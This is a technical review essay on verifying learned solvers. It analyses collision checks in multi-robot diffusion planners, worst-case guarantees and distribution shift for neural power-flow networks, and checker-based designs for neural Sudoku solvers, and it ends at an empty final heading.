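| Halfway between | (0, 0) | (0, 0.08) | 0.08 |
| Second time step | (0.03, 0) | (−0.03, 0.08) | 0.10 |

The plan meets the separation constraint at both time steps, but the discs overlap by 0.02 halfway between those steps. At 5 metres to the unit, this is 10 cm. Longer steps make the problem worse. If each robot moved 0.10 per step, two robots could swap places by driving straight through each other and still be 0.10 apart at both time steps.

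A margin prevents this. Assume that both robots move in a straight line at constant speed between time steps, and let δ be the farthest either can move in one step. Seen from robot A, robot B then moves along a straight line of length at most 2δ. If B comes closest to A at some point in the middle of this line, the nearer end of the line is at most δ away from that point. The closest approach, the distance to that end and the separation at that end form a right-angled triangle. If the separation at each time step is at least s, Pythagoras' theorem therefore gives

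closest approach ≥ √(s² − δ²).

To keep this at or above the required distance d, the planner has to enforce

s ≥ √(d² + δ²).

With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.06, s must be at least √0.0136, or about 0.117. For a robot and a stationary obstacle, only the robot moves, so δ/2 replaces δ and s must be at least about 0.104.

How much this matters for SMD depends on the length of its time steps, which the February 2025 version of the paper does not give. If a typical benchmark path of 1.2 units is divided into 20 steps, a robot moves 0.06 units per step. With 60 steps, it would move about 0.02 units per step, and two robots could come no closer than 0.098 units. They would then overlap by at most 1 cm on the 10-metre floor instead of 10 cm.

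The published scores do not show whether such collisions occurred. Liang and colleagues write that they check each generated path for collisions, but they do not say whether the check covers positions between time steps. If it does, a perfect score rules out these collisions for the tested problems, but if it tests only the listed positions, a plan like the one in the table counts as a success. Liang and colleagues released their code with the conference version, so others can inspect or replace the checker. An exact check takes little computation, since the closest approach of two points moving along straight lines has a simple formula and nine robots form only 36 pairs.

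### The same planner with a time limit

Liang, Koenig and Fioretto (August 2025) tested SMD again in *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, comparing it with a faster planner, DGD. They used four of the six map types and up to 18 robots. A planner now succeeded only if it found a collision-free plan within 900 seconds. Each group had 25 problems instead of 250, and the robots' radius was 0.04 instead of 0.05.

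| Nine robots | SMD, February | SMD, August | Mean time, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 100% | 504 s |
| Dense | 96.0% | 100% | 582 s |
| Room | 96.0% | 96% | 239 s |
| Shelf | 93.2% | 96% | 608 s |

The perfect score on dense maps is not evidence that SMD had improved. A planner that fails 4 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of solving 25 independent problems in a row, and smaller robots make the problems easier. Even when a planner solves all 25 problems, the upper bound on its failure rate is 11.3 percent, whether or not outcomes on the same map depend on each other.

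The other planners' scores changed much more. With nine robots on basic maps, Motion Planning Diffusion rose from 0 to 72 percent and MMD from 72.8 to 100 percent, but on shelf maps with nine robots, MMD fell from 44.8 to 8 percent. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the smaller robots cannot explain MMD's decline. The team also changed the training settings but does not discuss the discrepancy. Two success rates for the same planner on the same type of map may therefore not be comparable, even when largely the same researchers measured them.

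With 12 or more robots, SMD found no solution within the time limit on any of the four map types. This result depends heavily on the limit. On basic maps, the mean time rose from 77 seconds with three robots to 254 with six and 504 with nine, so 12 robots might have needed only a little more than 900 seconds. A half-hour limit could have given SMD a good score with 12 robots, and a five-minute limit would probably have made it fail many of the nine-robot problems it solved. The February paper mentions no time limit.

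A missing plan is also a different kind of failure from a collision, because robots without a plan can stand still, while robots following an infeasible one may crash. A success rate that counts both as failures is useful for choosing a planner for a busy warehouse, but assessing the planner's safety requires a separate rate for each.

DGD saves time by dividing the free space into convex regions that do not overlap. A grid search determines when each robot enters and leaves each region, and a diffusion model then generates the paths within each region, where the projection that keeps robots away from obstacles is convex and fast to compute. DGD uses the slower projection only to repair regions in which it detects a violation. With nine robots, it solved all 25 problems on each map type, in 17 to 80 seconds on average. With 18 robots, it solved 96 percent on basic maps, 76 percent on dense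 maps, 100 percent on room maps and 84 percent on shelf maps.

Convex regions also help between time steps. A straight line between two points in a convex region stays inside it, so a robot that remains in one region cannot cut through an obstacle, provided that the regions leave room for its radius. However, robots can still collide across the border between two regions. Liang and colleagues argue that each region is an independent problem because collision constraints apply only to robots in the same region, but this is true only if the robots are points rather than discs. Two robots of radius 0.04 can be on opposite sides of a border with their centres 0.02 apart, although they need to be at least 0.08 apart. A repair step that examines each region separately will miss this overlap, but a final check of all pairs would catch it. The paper lists interactions between neighbouring regions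 as future work, and it does not break down DGD's failures by cause.

The largest demonstration of DGD has 100 robots and 104 obstacles on a single map. The team includes the resulting paths but gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that DGD can solve a problem of this size but not how often it does. The robots also have a radius of 0.005 in the paper's units, and all 100 together cover less than a tenth of the area that 18 robots cover in the main tests.

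## Neural networks that set power-plant output

A test on 4,000 planning problems cannot guarantee the result on the next one. For many neural networks, researchers can compute a worst-case guarantee that covers every input in a stated range. They have done this for networks that set how much electricity each power plant produces. The computed worst cases are often several times larger than the worst results in the researchers' own tests. But a computed worst case holds only for the range, grid data and arithmetic used to compute it, and any of these can differ when the network is in use.

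### Optimal power flow

Suppose a city needs 100 MW of electricity. Plant A is far away and charges $20 per MWh, but its line to the city can carry only 70 MW. Plant B is in the city and charges $50 per MWh. Buying everything from A would cost $2,000 an hour and overload the line by 30 MW. The cheapest feasible choice is 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, for $2,900 an hour.

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator, line and voltage within its limits. Here e is the actual grid, with its present demand, its working lines and their true limits, and ê is the operator's data about it.

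Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Most grids use alternating current, so the full problem is called AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF). The voltage at each bus has a size and an angle, which describes its timing relative to other buses. The power on a line depends on products of the voltages at its two ends, so the feasible set is not convex. A common approximation, DC-OPF, treats all voltage sizes as fixed and ignores the resistance of the lines. This makes every constraint linear, but the solution may not satisfy the AC equations.

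According to Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, operators solve this problem every 5 to 15 minutes and need even faster solutions because of changing demand and local generation. A conventional solver starts a new search each time. A neural network trained on thousands of solved examples can predict the solution directly from the demand at each bus in a tiny fraction of the time.

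Neural networks suit the small example well. If the city's demand is d MW, plant B should produce max(0, d − 70) MW, which is zero when demand is at most 70 MW and the excess over 70 MW otherwise. Most of the networks in this section consist of units called ReLUs, which compute this kind of function. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

### The largest violation of a network with two units

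Suppose that training has produced a slightly wrong network with two ReLU units. It sets the output of plant B to

B = max(0, d − 72) − 0.5 · max(0, d − 90),

and plant A supplies the rest. The line then carries d − B, and the violation is the amount by which this exceeds 70 MW.

Verification begins with a range of inputs, here all demands from 60 to 100 MW. Each unit in the network is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find.

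| Demand | First unit | Second unit | Flow on the line | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 72 MW | off | off | d | 2 MW |
| 72 to 90 MW | on | off | 72 MW | 2 MW |
| 90 to 100 MW | on | on | 72 + 0.5 · (d − 90) | 7 MW, at d = 100 |

The fourth combination, with only the second unit on, is impossible because d would have to be both below 72 and above 90. The worst case is therefore exactly 7 MW. A tester who tried a thousand demands between 60 and 90 MW would have seen no violation above 2 MW.

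A network with 150 units has 2^150 combinations, too many to list. Researchers therefore write the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u, output h and switch b, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

The input of the first unit is z = d − 72, which lies between −12 and 28. If b = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. If b = 0, the first and third force h to be zero, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. A general-purpose solver searches for the values of d and the switches that maximize the violation. It can rule out large groups of combinations at once by showing that none of them could produce a larger violation than the worst found so far. When the search finishes, the largest violation found is the exact maximum.

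A faster approach computes bounds layer by layer. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 28 and the second's between 0 and 10. The flow is d minus the first output plus half the second, so it cannot exceed 100 − 0 + 5 = 105 MW. This limits the violation to at most 35 MW, a bound that is valid but five times the actual maximum. It is too high because the calculation combines a demand of 100 MW with a first-unit output of 0, which cannot occur together.

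Straight lines can preserve part of the connection between demand and the units. The first unit's output is always at least d − 72, and over this range the second's is at most 0.25 · (d − 60). The flow is therefore at most

d − (d − 72) + 0.125 · (d − 60) = 72 + 0.125 · (d − 60),

which is 77 MW at d = 100. This matches the exact answer of 7 MW. But if the program had used 0 as the lower line for the first unit, which is also valid, it would have arrived at 105 MW again. Newer verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of these lines to tighten the bound, and if it is still too loose, they split the problem into cases. In a large network some slack usually remains when time runs out, and the certified violation is then higher than the true maximum.

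### Average, maximum and worst case

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced worst-case guarantees of this kind for networks that solve DC-OPF. They tested grids of 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For each grid, they used a conventional program to solve DC-OPF for 100,000 random demand patterns, then trained five networks of 150 ReLU units each on 80 percent of these cases. The table gives violations of generator limits in MW, averaged over the five networks.

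| Grid | Average on the test set | Largest among all samples | Computed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 57 buses | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average violation was about 0.2 percent of the maximum load. The largest violation in the data was 18 times the average, and the computed worst case was nearly seven times that largest violation, at 23.5 percent of the maximum load. For lines on the same grid, the worst case was 32.7 times the largest violation in the data. On the 57-bus grid, the method showed that no demand in the range could overload a line.

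In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator (plant A in the small example). This generator makes up the difference between demand and the predicted output of the others, so the errors in all the other predictions add up there.

Random samples miss these cases because the worst inputs lie at the edge of the range. Suppose a large violation occurs only if ten particular loads are each in the top tenth of their range. If the loads vary independently, a random sample meets this condition once in 10 billion tries. Finding no such violation in 100,000 samples bounds its probability at about 0.003 percent but does not bound its size.

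The worst case may never occur in practice. Neighbouring towns tend to use more electricity at the same time, so having one at its minimum while the next is at its maximum could be physically possible but very unlikely. The method can exclude such combinations if someone rules them out with linear conditions, such as a limit on the difference between two loads. The guarantee then also depends on those conditions being true.

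One step in the 2020 method also weakens the claim that its results are exact. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the switches of units that were on for every sample or off for every sample, which was more than half of the units. In the small example, if no sample had a demand above 90 MW, the second unit would have been off for every sample. Fixing its switch at 0 would exclude all demands above 90 MW from the search, and the program would report a worst case of 2 MW instead of 7. The results in the table are therefore exact only if no demand in the range switches any of the fixed units to the other state, and the paper does not prove this. With 100,000 samples, most of those units probably are constant, but the true worst cases could be higher than the table shows.

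Venzke and colleagues also found that training a network on a wider range of loads than it will be used on lowers the worst case. They reused the networks trained on loads of 60 to 100 percent but computed the worst case only for loads of 68 to 92 percent. On the three grids they examined, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original value.

### Alternating current and 793 buses

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, October 2025) extended the method to alternating current and to grids of up to 793 buses. It compared two kinds of network. A power network predicts the generator settings, and a separate power-flow solver then calculates the resulting voltages and line flows. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give all other quantities from these voltages. A verifier can bound formulas, but it has no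 direct way to follow a solver that repeats its steps until they converge. For the power network, it can therefore bound only the generator settings, not the line flows.

The AC formulas multiply voltages, and the verifier has to replace these products with straight-line bounds too. If two numbers can each range from 0.9 to 1.1, the bounds on their product when both equal 1 are 0.99 and 1.01. If the numbers can range from 0.8 to 1.2, the bounds widen to 0.96 and 1.04. Doubling the range quadruples the gap between the bounds, so a network with loose bounds in its early layers can end up with very loose ones at the output.

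Giraud and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on the certified worst-case violation over the whole range of demands, again with each load between 60 and 100 percent. Ordinary training penalizes violations only at the sampled demands. After training, a slower and more precise verifier tested one threshold after another. If it proved that no violation exceeded the threshold, the program tried a lower one, and otherwise a higher one. A test that ran out of time counted as unproven, so the final threshold is always a valid upper bound on the largest violation.

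The test set of 5,000 samples was the only random search for violations. The table shows the voltage network's largest violations in per-unit values. One unit of voltage is the bus's normal voltage, and one unit of power is 100 MW by the usual convention.

| Largest violation | Ordinary training, test set | Ordinary training, certified | Trained against the worst case, test set | Trained against the worst case, certified |
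|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator power, 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| Voltage, 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Generator power, 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Voltage, 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

For the ordinary network, generator violations on the 300-bus test set averaged about 0.02 units, but the largest was 3.80. On the 793-bus grid, the average was about 0.001 units. The averages therefore don't show the large violations on these grids either.

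An error of 3,820 units is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the total demand on the grid, and the network is very unlikely ever to produce it. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large numbers mainly to loose bounds and the verifier's 300-second search limit. The true worst case lies between 0.75 and 3,820 units for the ordinary network, and between 0.76 and 4.66 units for the network trained against the worst case.

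Training against the worst case lowered the certified violation by a factor of about 820, but the true worst case may have fallen much less, because part of the improvement comes from the network being easier to verify. The new bound is still useful because an operator can plan for a violation of 4.66 units but not for one of 3,820. On the test set, the new training made little difference to generator power and increased the largest voltage violation on the 793-bus grid from 0.01 to 0.05.

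Giraud and colleagues state in the abstract that they verified all operational constraints, meaning that the verifier computed a bound on the violation of each limit. Most of these bounds are above zero, so violations are not ruled out. A voltage 0.35 units outside its limits is off by more than a third of the normal voltage, which they say might still be too much for widespread use. For line flows, the certified violation reached zero only on the 57-bus grid. It fell from 5.28 to 0.71 on the 300-bus grid and from 38.33 to 2.12 on the 793-bus grid.

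The certified limits also leave out one of the main constraints, that the power arriving at each bus must match what consumers there draw. On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary network's predictions missed the active power (the part that does useful work) of individual loads by 10.5 percent on average, counting surpluses and shortfalls alike. Training against the worst case raised this error to 15.1 percent. Across the whole grid, surpluses and shortfalls largely cancelled, so the total was off by only about 1 percent for both networks. The power network has no such mismatch, because the power-flow solver enforces the balance at every bus. But running the solver cuts the speedup over conventional optimization on this grid from about 60,000 times to 140 times.

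### Demand outside the range and new limits

A certified worst case applies only to the range of inputs covered by the proof. For demands up to 100 MW, the two-unit network is proven to overload the line by at most 7 MW, but at a demand of 110 MW it overloads the line by 12 MW. The proof also depends on the line's limit. If hot weather reduces that limit from 70 to 60 MW, the violation at a demand of 100 MW rises to 17 MW. The network cannot adjust to the lower limit because its only input is the demand.

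In *ML-OPF-Bench* (October 2026), Liu, He and colleagues tested how much such changes matter. They trained networks on a 118-bus grid under typical conditions, then tested them without retraining under two other conditions. In one, demand varied about twice as much as in training. The other combined much heavier demand with different operating limits. The prediction error in the table is the average error in generator output as a percentage of the average correct output. The overload is the worst line's overload in each sample, averaged over the samples.

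| Method | Error, typical | Error, more variable demand | Error, heavy demand and new limits | Overload, heavy demand and new limits | Time per problem, heavy demand and new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, ordinary network | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% | 0.4 ms |
| DC, network trained with penalties | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | 212% | 0.4 ms |
| DC, the same with projection | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% | 7.4 ms |
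| AC, ordinary network | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% | 13 ms |
| AC, network followed by a conventional solver | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% | 600 ms |

More variable demand roughly doubled the error of the DC networks. The rise from 0.711 to 78.020 percent occurred only when demand and the limits changed together, so the benchmark does not show how much of the rise is due to demand alone. The ordinary DC network's settings cost 29 percent less than the correct solution because they violated the limits.

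Only the two methods with a correction step kept violations low. The first projects the predicted settings onto the feasible set, which is easy for DC-OPF because the set is convex. The second tests the prediction and runs a full AC-OPF solver if the test fails. Both correction steps received the new limits. The penalized networks had learned the old limits during training, and their violations were about as large as the ordinary network's.

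In the comparison under typical conditions, the AC prediction failed its test on every sample, so the conventional solver ran every time. On a 300-bus grid, the solver also failed on 108 of 1,000 samples, and for those samples the program returned the network's uncorrected result.

The AC averages in the benchmark leave out samples for which the power-flow solver found no solution. On the 300-bus grid, one method's averages cover only 3.3 percent of the samples. Under heavy demand and new limits, another method had no usable samples. A low average violation is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of samples it covers.

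### Lines out of service

Storms, faults and maintenance can take lines out of service and change the grid's layout. A network whose only input is demand cannot account for a missing line. Venzke and colleagues therefore assume a fixed layout, so their guarantees no longer hold when a line fails.

Arowolo and Cremer used a graph neural network, which takes the grid's layout as part of its input. It represents buses, generators and loads as points, connects them along the lines and transformers, and passes information between neighbours. A second component shares information across the whole grid. If the operator's data show that a line is out, the network receives a different graph.

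They trained the network only on complete grids and then tested it with one line or generator missing. In several of these tests, the cost of its settings was within 3 percent of the best solution's, while on complete grids it was within 1 percent. Outages that strongly affected the grid required extra training examples, but they found that a small selection was enough.

A solution can have nearly the correct cost and still be infeasible. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a simple linear formula came within 0.003 percent of the correct cost on a 300-bus DC grid but violated the grid's limits. The graph network's design keeps generator settings and voltages within their limits but does not enforce the line limits or the power balance at each bus.

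### Correcting the output with a power-flow solver

Running a full AC-OPF solver after every prediction defeats the purpose of the network. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) uses a power-flow solver instead. An AC-OPF solver searches for the best settings, while a power-flow solver calculates what happens on the grid under given settings, which is a much easier problem.

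The program first runs a power-flow solver to calculate the voltages and line flows the predicted settings would produce, then compares them with the limits. If all are within tolerance, it returns the settings. If not, it calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the total violation, moves the settings in the direction that reduces it, and runs the solver again. It repeats this until the settings pass or the solver has run 40 times.

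The team tested three existing methods on a 14-bus model of part of the American grid in 1962. They trained each method under normal conditions and tested it on 1,000 problems from each of five scenarios.

| Share of feasible results | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | All three after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
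| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Demand shifted between places | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |

FSNet, which already reduces violations in repeated steps, needed little correction. The other two methods were almost perfect under normal conditions but failed completely under extreme weather and light load, so testing them only under normal conditions would not have revealed these failures.

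With the correction, the average time per problem rose from 32.8 to 69.6 milliseconds for DeepOPF and from 29.0 to 67.8 for PINN. A conventional AC-OPF solver took 219.7 milliseconds. DeepOPF's corrected settings cost 4 percent more than the best of five runs of that solver, and PINN's cost 1 percent more. FSNet's settings cost 10 percent more with or without the correction.

If the problems are independent, each perfect score on 1,000 problems puts an upper bound of 0.30 percent on the failure rate in that scenario. Afrin and Ardakanian do not claim that the method always succeeds. The power-flow solver may find no solution, or the settings may still violate a limit after 40 attempts. In either case, the program reports a failure, and the operator can switch to a conventional solver. They have not yet tested the method on larger grids.

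The correction step also relies on the operator's data. Suppose the 70 MW connection in the small example consists of two lines that can carry 35 MW each, and one has failed but the database doesn't show it. The power-flow solver divides the 70 MW between two lines and finds no violation. In reality, the remaining line carries all 70 MW, twice its limit. The settings therefore lie in C(ê) but not in C(e).

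### The function in the proof and the program that runs

Even if the data are correct and the demand is within the certified range, the proof may describe a slightly different function from the one the program computes. Verifiers normally assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation.

A number in single precision, a common format for neural networks, has 24 binary digits. It can represent 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The calculation

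2^24 + 1 − 2^24

therefore gives 0 in single precision, because the computer rounds the first sum back down to 2^24. In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. The order of the operations matters too. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1 in both formats. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, so the order can differ from one device to another.

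Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a bound on a network's exact function may not hold for the output of the deployed program, even if the verifier accounts for its own rounding errors. The deployed program may round differently or add numbers in a different order. They also show that an attacker could exploit this difference with a network that passes verification but behaves differently in use.

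For an ordinary power-grid network, rounding at the last step is a minor problem. In single precision, a voltage close to 1 unit has a rounding error of at most about 0.00000006. Giraud and colleagues give an example of a line where calculating the current multiplies any voltage error by 5,000. The rounding error becomes 0.0003 units, while a prediction error of 0.01 in the same voltage becomes 50 units. Rounding errors also build up over the layers of the network, but engineers can allow for them with a small safety margin if they can bound the total.

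A margin helps less if the program turns numbers into categories. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, found that this happens in GridSFM-Open, a published network for AC-OPF. Before the network runs, a program estimates the direction of the power flow on each line and gives it to the network as a category. If the flow is almost zero, rounding errors determine the direction, so a tiny numerical difference can change the category the network receives.

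They also described the same grid in different ways, for example by listing the buses in another order or splitting one generator into two equivalent ones. A correct program should give the same answer each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. They tested 17 configurations, two with trained weights and 15 with random weights, on 13 such changes, and every configuration failed at least six. A different answer can still be feasible, because an AC-OPF problem can have several feasible solutions. But a proof for one way of listing the buses does not automatically apply to another.

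In a separate experiment on a 500-bus grid, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair added such rewritten descriptions to the training data. One of their networks then appeared far more consistent, mostly because graphics processors and ordinary processors had calculated some of the input features differently. All the predictions they evaluated in this experiment still violated the AC constraints.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by verifying the complete program, including data preparation, with the number format and order of operations it will use. This is much harder than verifying the exact mathematical function. A simpler precaution is to check each set of generator settings the deployed program produces, using a separate double-precision calculation and a margin larger than that calculation's rounding error.

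## Sudoku solvers and the checking of each answer

A computer can check a finished Sudoku in less than a microsecond, and the rules never change, whereas checking generator settings takes a power-flow calculation and accurate data about the power grid. Sudoku therefore shows what checking each output achieves under nearly ideal conditions. Neural networks that solve almost every easy puzzle fail on many harder ones, and a checker catches every answer that breaks a rule. But if a camera misreads a printed digit, the checker can accept a solution to a different puzzle.

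### Why researchers use Sudoku

A Sudoku board has 81 cells, some of which contain given digits. The solver fills in the others so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) counts 324 constraints, the same for every board: one digit in each of the 81 cells, and each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

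They chose Sudoku because a tester can change its difficulty without changing anything else. Boards with fewer given digits usually leave more to work out. If a network does worse on them, the cause cannot be a new rule or task.

### Perfect on easier boards, wrong on harder ones

The main evidence comes from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. They trained networks on boards with 31 to 42 given digits, then tested them on similar boards and on harder ones with 17 to 34. The table gives the percentage of boards solved completely by some of their networks and by earlier ones.

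| Network | 31–42 given digits | 17–34 given digits |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary transformer | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Recurrent transformer | 100.0% | 30.3% |
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN | 100.0% | 89.5% |

SATNet learns logical rules from examples and treats yes-or-no choices as continuous values while searching for a solution. It must then round these values, which can break a rule. Kong and colleagues take SATNet's 3.2 percent figure from this table, which credits the SATNet row to the 2019 paper that introduced the network.

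Miyato and colleagues designed AKOrN, a network whose units are fixed-length vectors that rotate in response to the input and one another. Running more rotation steps raised its accuracy on the harder Sudoku boards from 17 to 52 percent. To reach 89.5 percent, the team ran 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting positions, or 524,288 steps per board, and kept one of the 4,096 answers.

The recurrent transformer and AKOrN both solved every easier board, but their scores on the harder boards were 59 points apart. The easier test had 1,000 boards, so a perfect score puts an upper bound of 0.30 percent on the failure rate for boards of that kind. AKOrN failed on 10.5 percent of the harder boards, which is 35 times that bound.

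### Accuracy and the validity of one grid

An accuracy of 89.5 percent is measured over a set of boards, so it does not show whether a particular finished grid is right, which is what a user needs to know. Kong and colleagues argue that a network cannot show this either, however much computation it uses.

AKOrN produces a number called the energy, which tends to be low when the answer is correct. Miyato and colleagues used it to pick one of 4,096 answers to each board, and this worked better than a majority vote. But the answer with the lowest energy was still wrong on 10.5 percent of the harder boards, so the energy is useful for ranking answers but does not prove that any of them is correct.

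A checker tests each grid separately. The procedure that Kong and colleagues publish tests whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits. It does not compare the grid with the given digits, so a program that returned the same memorized solution for every puzzle would pass every time. A complete check must also confirm that every given digit is still in place. If the puzzle has only one solution, a grid that passes both tests must be that solution.

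The checker also needs to be exact. Oruganti (2026), in *Differentiable Symbolic Planning*, trained a network to judge whether a grid map has any open route from start to goal. On maps larger than those in training, it correctly judged 99.9 percent of the maps with a route but only 94.8 percent of those without one, so it would approve about one impossible map in 19. It also gives no route to inspect. Using such a network as the checker would replace the exact check of each output with an accuracy rate measured on test cases.

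### Propose, check and solve

Kong and colleagues combine a network with a checker and a conventional solver:

1. The network proposes a grid.
2. The checker tests it. If the grid passes, the program returns it.
3. If the grid fails, the checker lists the conflicts, for example two 5s in row 3, and the network tries again with this information.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the conventional solver takes over. It either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

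Every answer must pass through the checker or the solver, so no answer is invalid, however bad the network is. This assumes that both programs are free of errors and that the check includes the given digits.

The benefit of repeated proposals depends on whether all boards are equally hard for the network. If each proposal passes with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that all k proposals fail is (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.52, close to AKOrN's accuracy before it used many starting positions, ten proposals would almost always be enough.

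Suppose instead that the network always solves half the boards, solves another 40 percent with probability 0.05 per attempt, and never solves the remaining 10 percent. Its average accuracy is again 52 percent.

| Proposals per board | No valid grid, all boards alike | No valid grid, boards differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 34% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 10.2% |

In the second case, no number of proposals brings the failures below 10 percent. AKOrN's results don't show which case is closer to the truth. On some of the boards AKOrN got wrong, its 4,096 answers may have included a correct one that a checker would have found but selection by energy missed.

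When no proposal passes, the program must not release the last one. One of the power-grid programs in the previous section did release its last proposal when its solver failed. A Sudoku solver always finishes, but a solver for a large scheduling problem may run for days. The designer then needs a time limit and a safe response for when it expires, such as reporting that the program has no answer.

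The design saves no time on Sudoku itself. Kong and colleagues estimate about 10 milliseconds for a network's answer and about 42 microseconds for Tdoku, a fast conventional solver, on the hardest puzzles. Tdoku alone would therefore finish about 240 times sooner than the network. Proposals pay off only if

network time + checking time < share of boards accepted × solver time.

If the network takes 10 milliseconds and the checker accepts 89.5 percent of its grids, using the network saves time only if the solver takes more than about 11 milliseconds. In practice the threshold is far higher, because AKOrN needed thousands of runs per board to reach 89.5 percent. A network makes more sense where solving is slow, or where the input is a photograph that the solver cannot read.

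### When a check should be mandatory

Kong and colleagues limit their argument that neural networks need a checker to cases where someone can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer takes little computation compared with solving the problem, and violations have serious consequences.

Kong and colleagues also cite results from other fields, which support the design to different degrees. In theorem proving, BFS-Prover-V2 solved 95.08 percent of the problems in a benchmark, and the proof checker Lean verified every step it accepted. BFS-Prover-V2 found no proof for the remaining problems, but it did not present a false one as correct. In programming, GPT-4 raised its success rate from 80 to 91 percent by revising its programs after running tests it had written itself. Kong and colleagues list this as a certified rate too, although 9 percent of the final programs were still wrong. A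 program can pass a few tests and still be wrong on other inputs.

They say a purely neural system would refute them if it violated the constraints on fewer than 1 percent of boards, on a test that was announced in advance and differed from the training data. The system could not use a solver or checker while running or have the constraints built into its structure.

This criterion does not quite fit their argument. A network with a violation rate of 0.5 percent would meet it and refute the prediction that learning alone cannot get below 1 percent. But 1 grid in 200 would still be invalid, and only a check could identify it, so their case for checking each grid would be as strong as before.

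They base that prediction mainly on AKOrN and on ConsFormer, a 2025 network that improves its answer in repeated rounds. Running ConsFormer for five times as many rounds raised its score by only about 12 percentage points, and it levelled off well short of 100 percent. They also report that GPT-5 solved 33 percent of the hardest set in Sudoku-Bench. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Sudoku-Bench uses variants of the puzzle, so that score does not show how newer reasoning models do on ordinary boards with few given digits. They also cite a proof that every such model is wrong on some inputs, but the proof is consistent with any failure rate above zero, including one far below 1 percent.

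### Constraints inside the network

The criterion excludes networks with built-in constraints because these can guarantee valid outputs without a separate checker. CAffNet does this for linear inequalities. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) does it for choices among a fixed set of options, such as the digits in a Sudoku. Related methods do it for the words of a text in a required format.

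The Casper layer takes the network's probabilities for each cell and goes through the cells in order. If the network gives a cell a probability of 0.5 for the digit 5, 0.3 for 3 and 0.2 for 8, but the row already contains a 5, Casper picks the most probable digit still allowed, which is 3. It then shifts the probabilities just enough to make 3 the most probable, to 0.405 for 3 and 0.395 for 5.

Choosing cell by cell can lead to a dead end. If the first cell can be 1 or 2 and the second can only be 1, choosing 1 for the first leaves nothing for the second. Casper avoids this by working out all such consequences before it runs. In this case, it works out that the first cell must not be 1. Konathala and colleagues prove that Casper's output then satisfies every constraint, if the constraints do not contradict one another.

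The computation needed for this preparation can grow exponentially with the number of cells that affect one another. Even for the nine cells of a single row, the bound in the paper contains the factor 9^9, or about 387 million. A whole board would need too much computation, so Konathala and colleagues apply the layer to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes separately. The proof then covers each of these on its own but not the whole board. If the correction for a column changes a cell from 1 to 2, the row through that cell may end up with two 2s.

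In the Sudoku experiment, one network read handwritten digits from images of the boards and a second completed the grid. With Casper, 66.0 percent of the completed boards were correct, compared with 25.2 percent for the best competing method. A third network then blanked out doubtful cells and a conventional solver refilled them, which raised the figures to 84.7 percent for Casper and 81.0 percent for the competing method. This extra step removed much of Casper's advantage.

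Casper did better at finding routes across a map of 30 by 30 squares. The team kept the preparation manageable by rewriting the constraints as a sequence of moves, each depending only on the one before. All of Casper's routes were valid, compared with fewer than 7 percent for the competing methods that finished in time. However, the task was to find the lowest-cost route, and only 12.1 percent of Casper's routes met that goal.

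### A valid grid for the wrong puzzle

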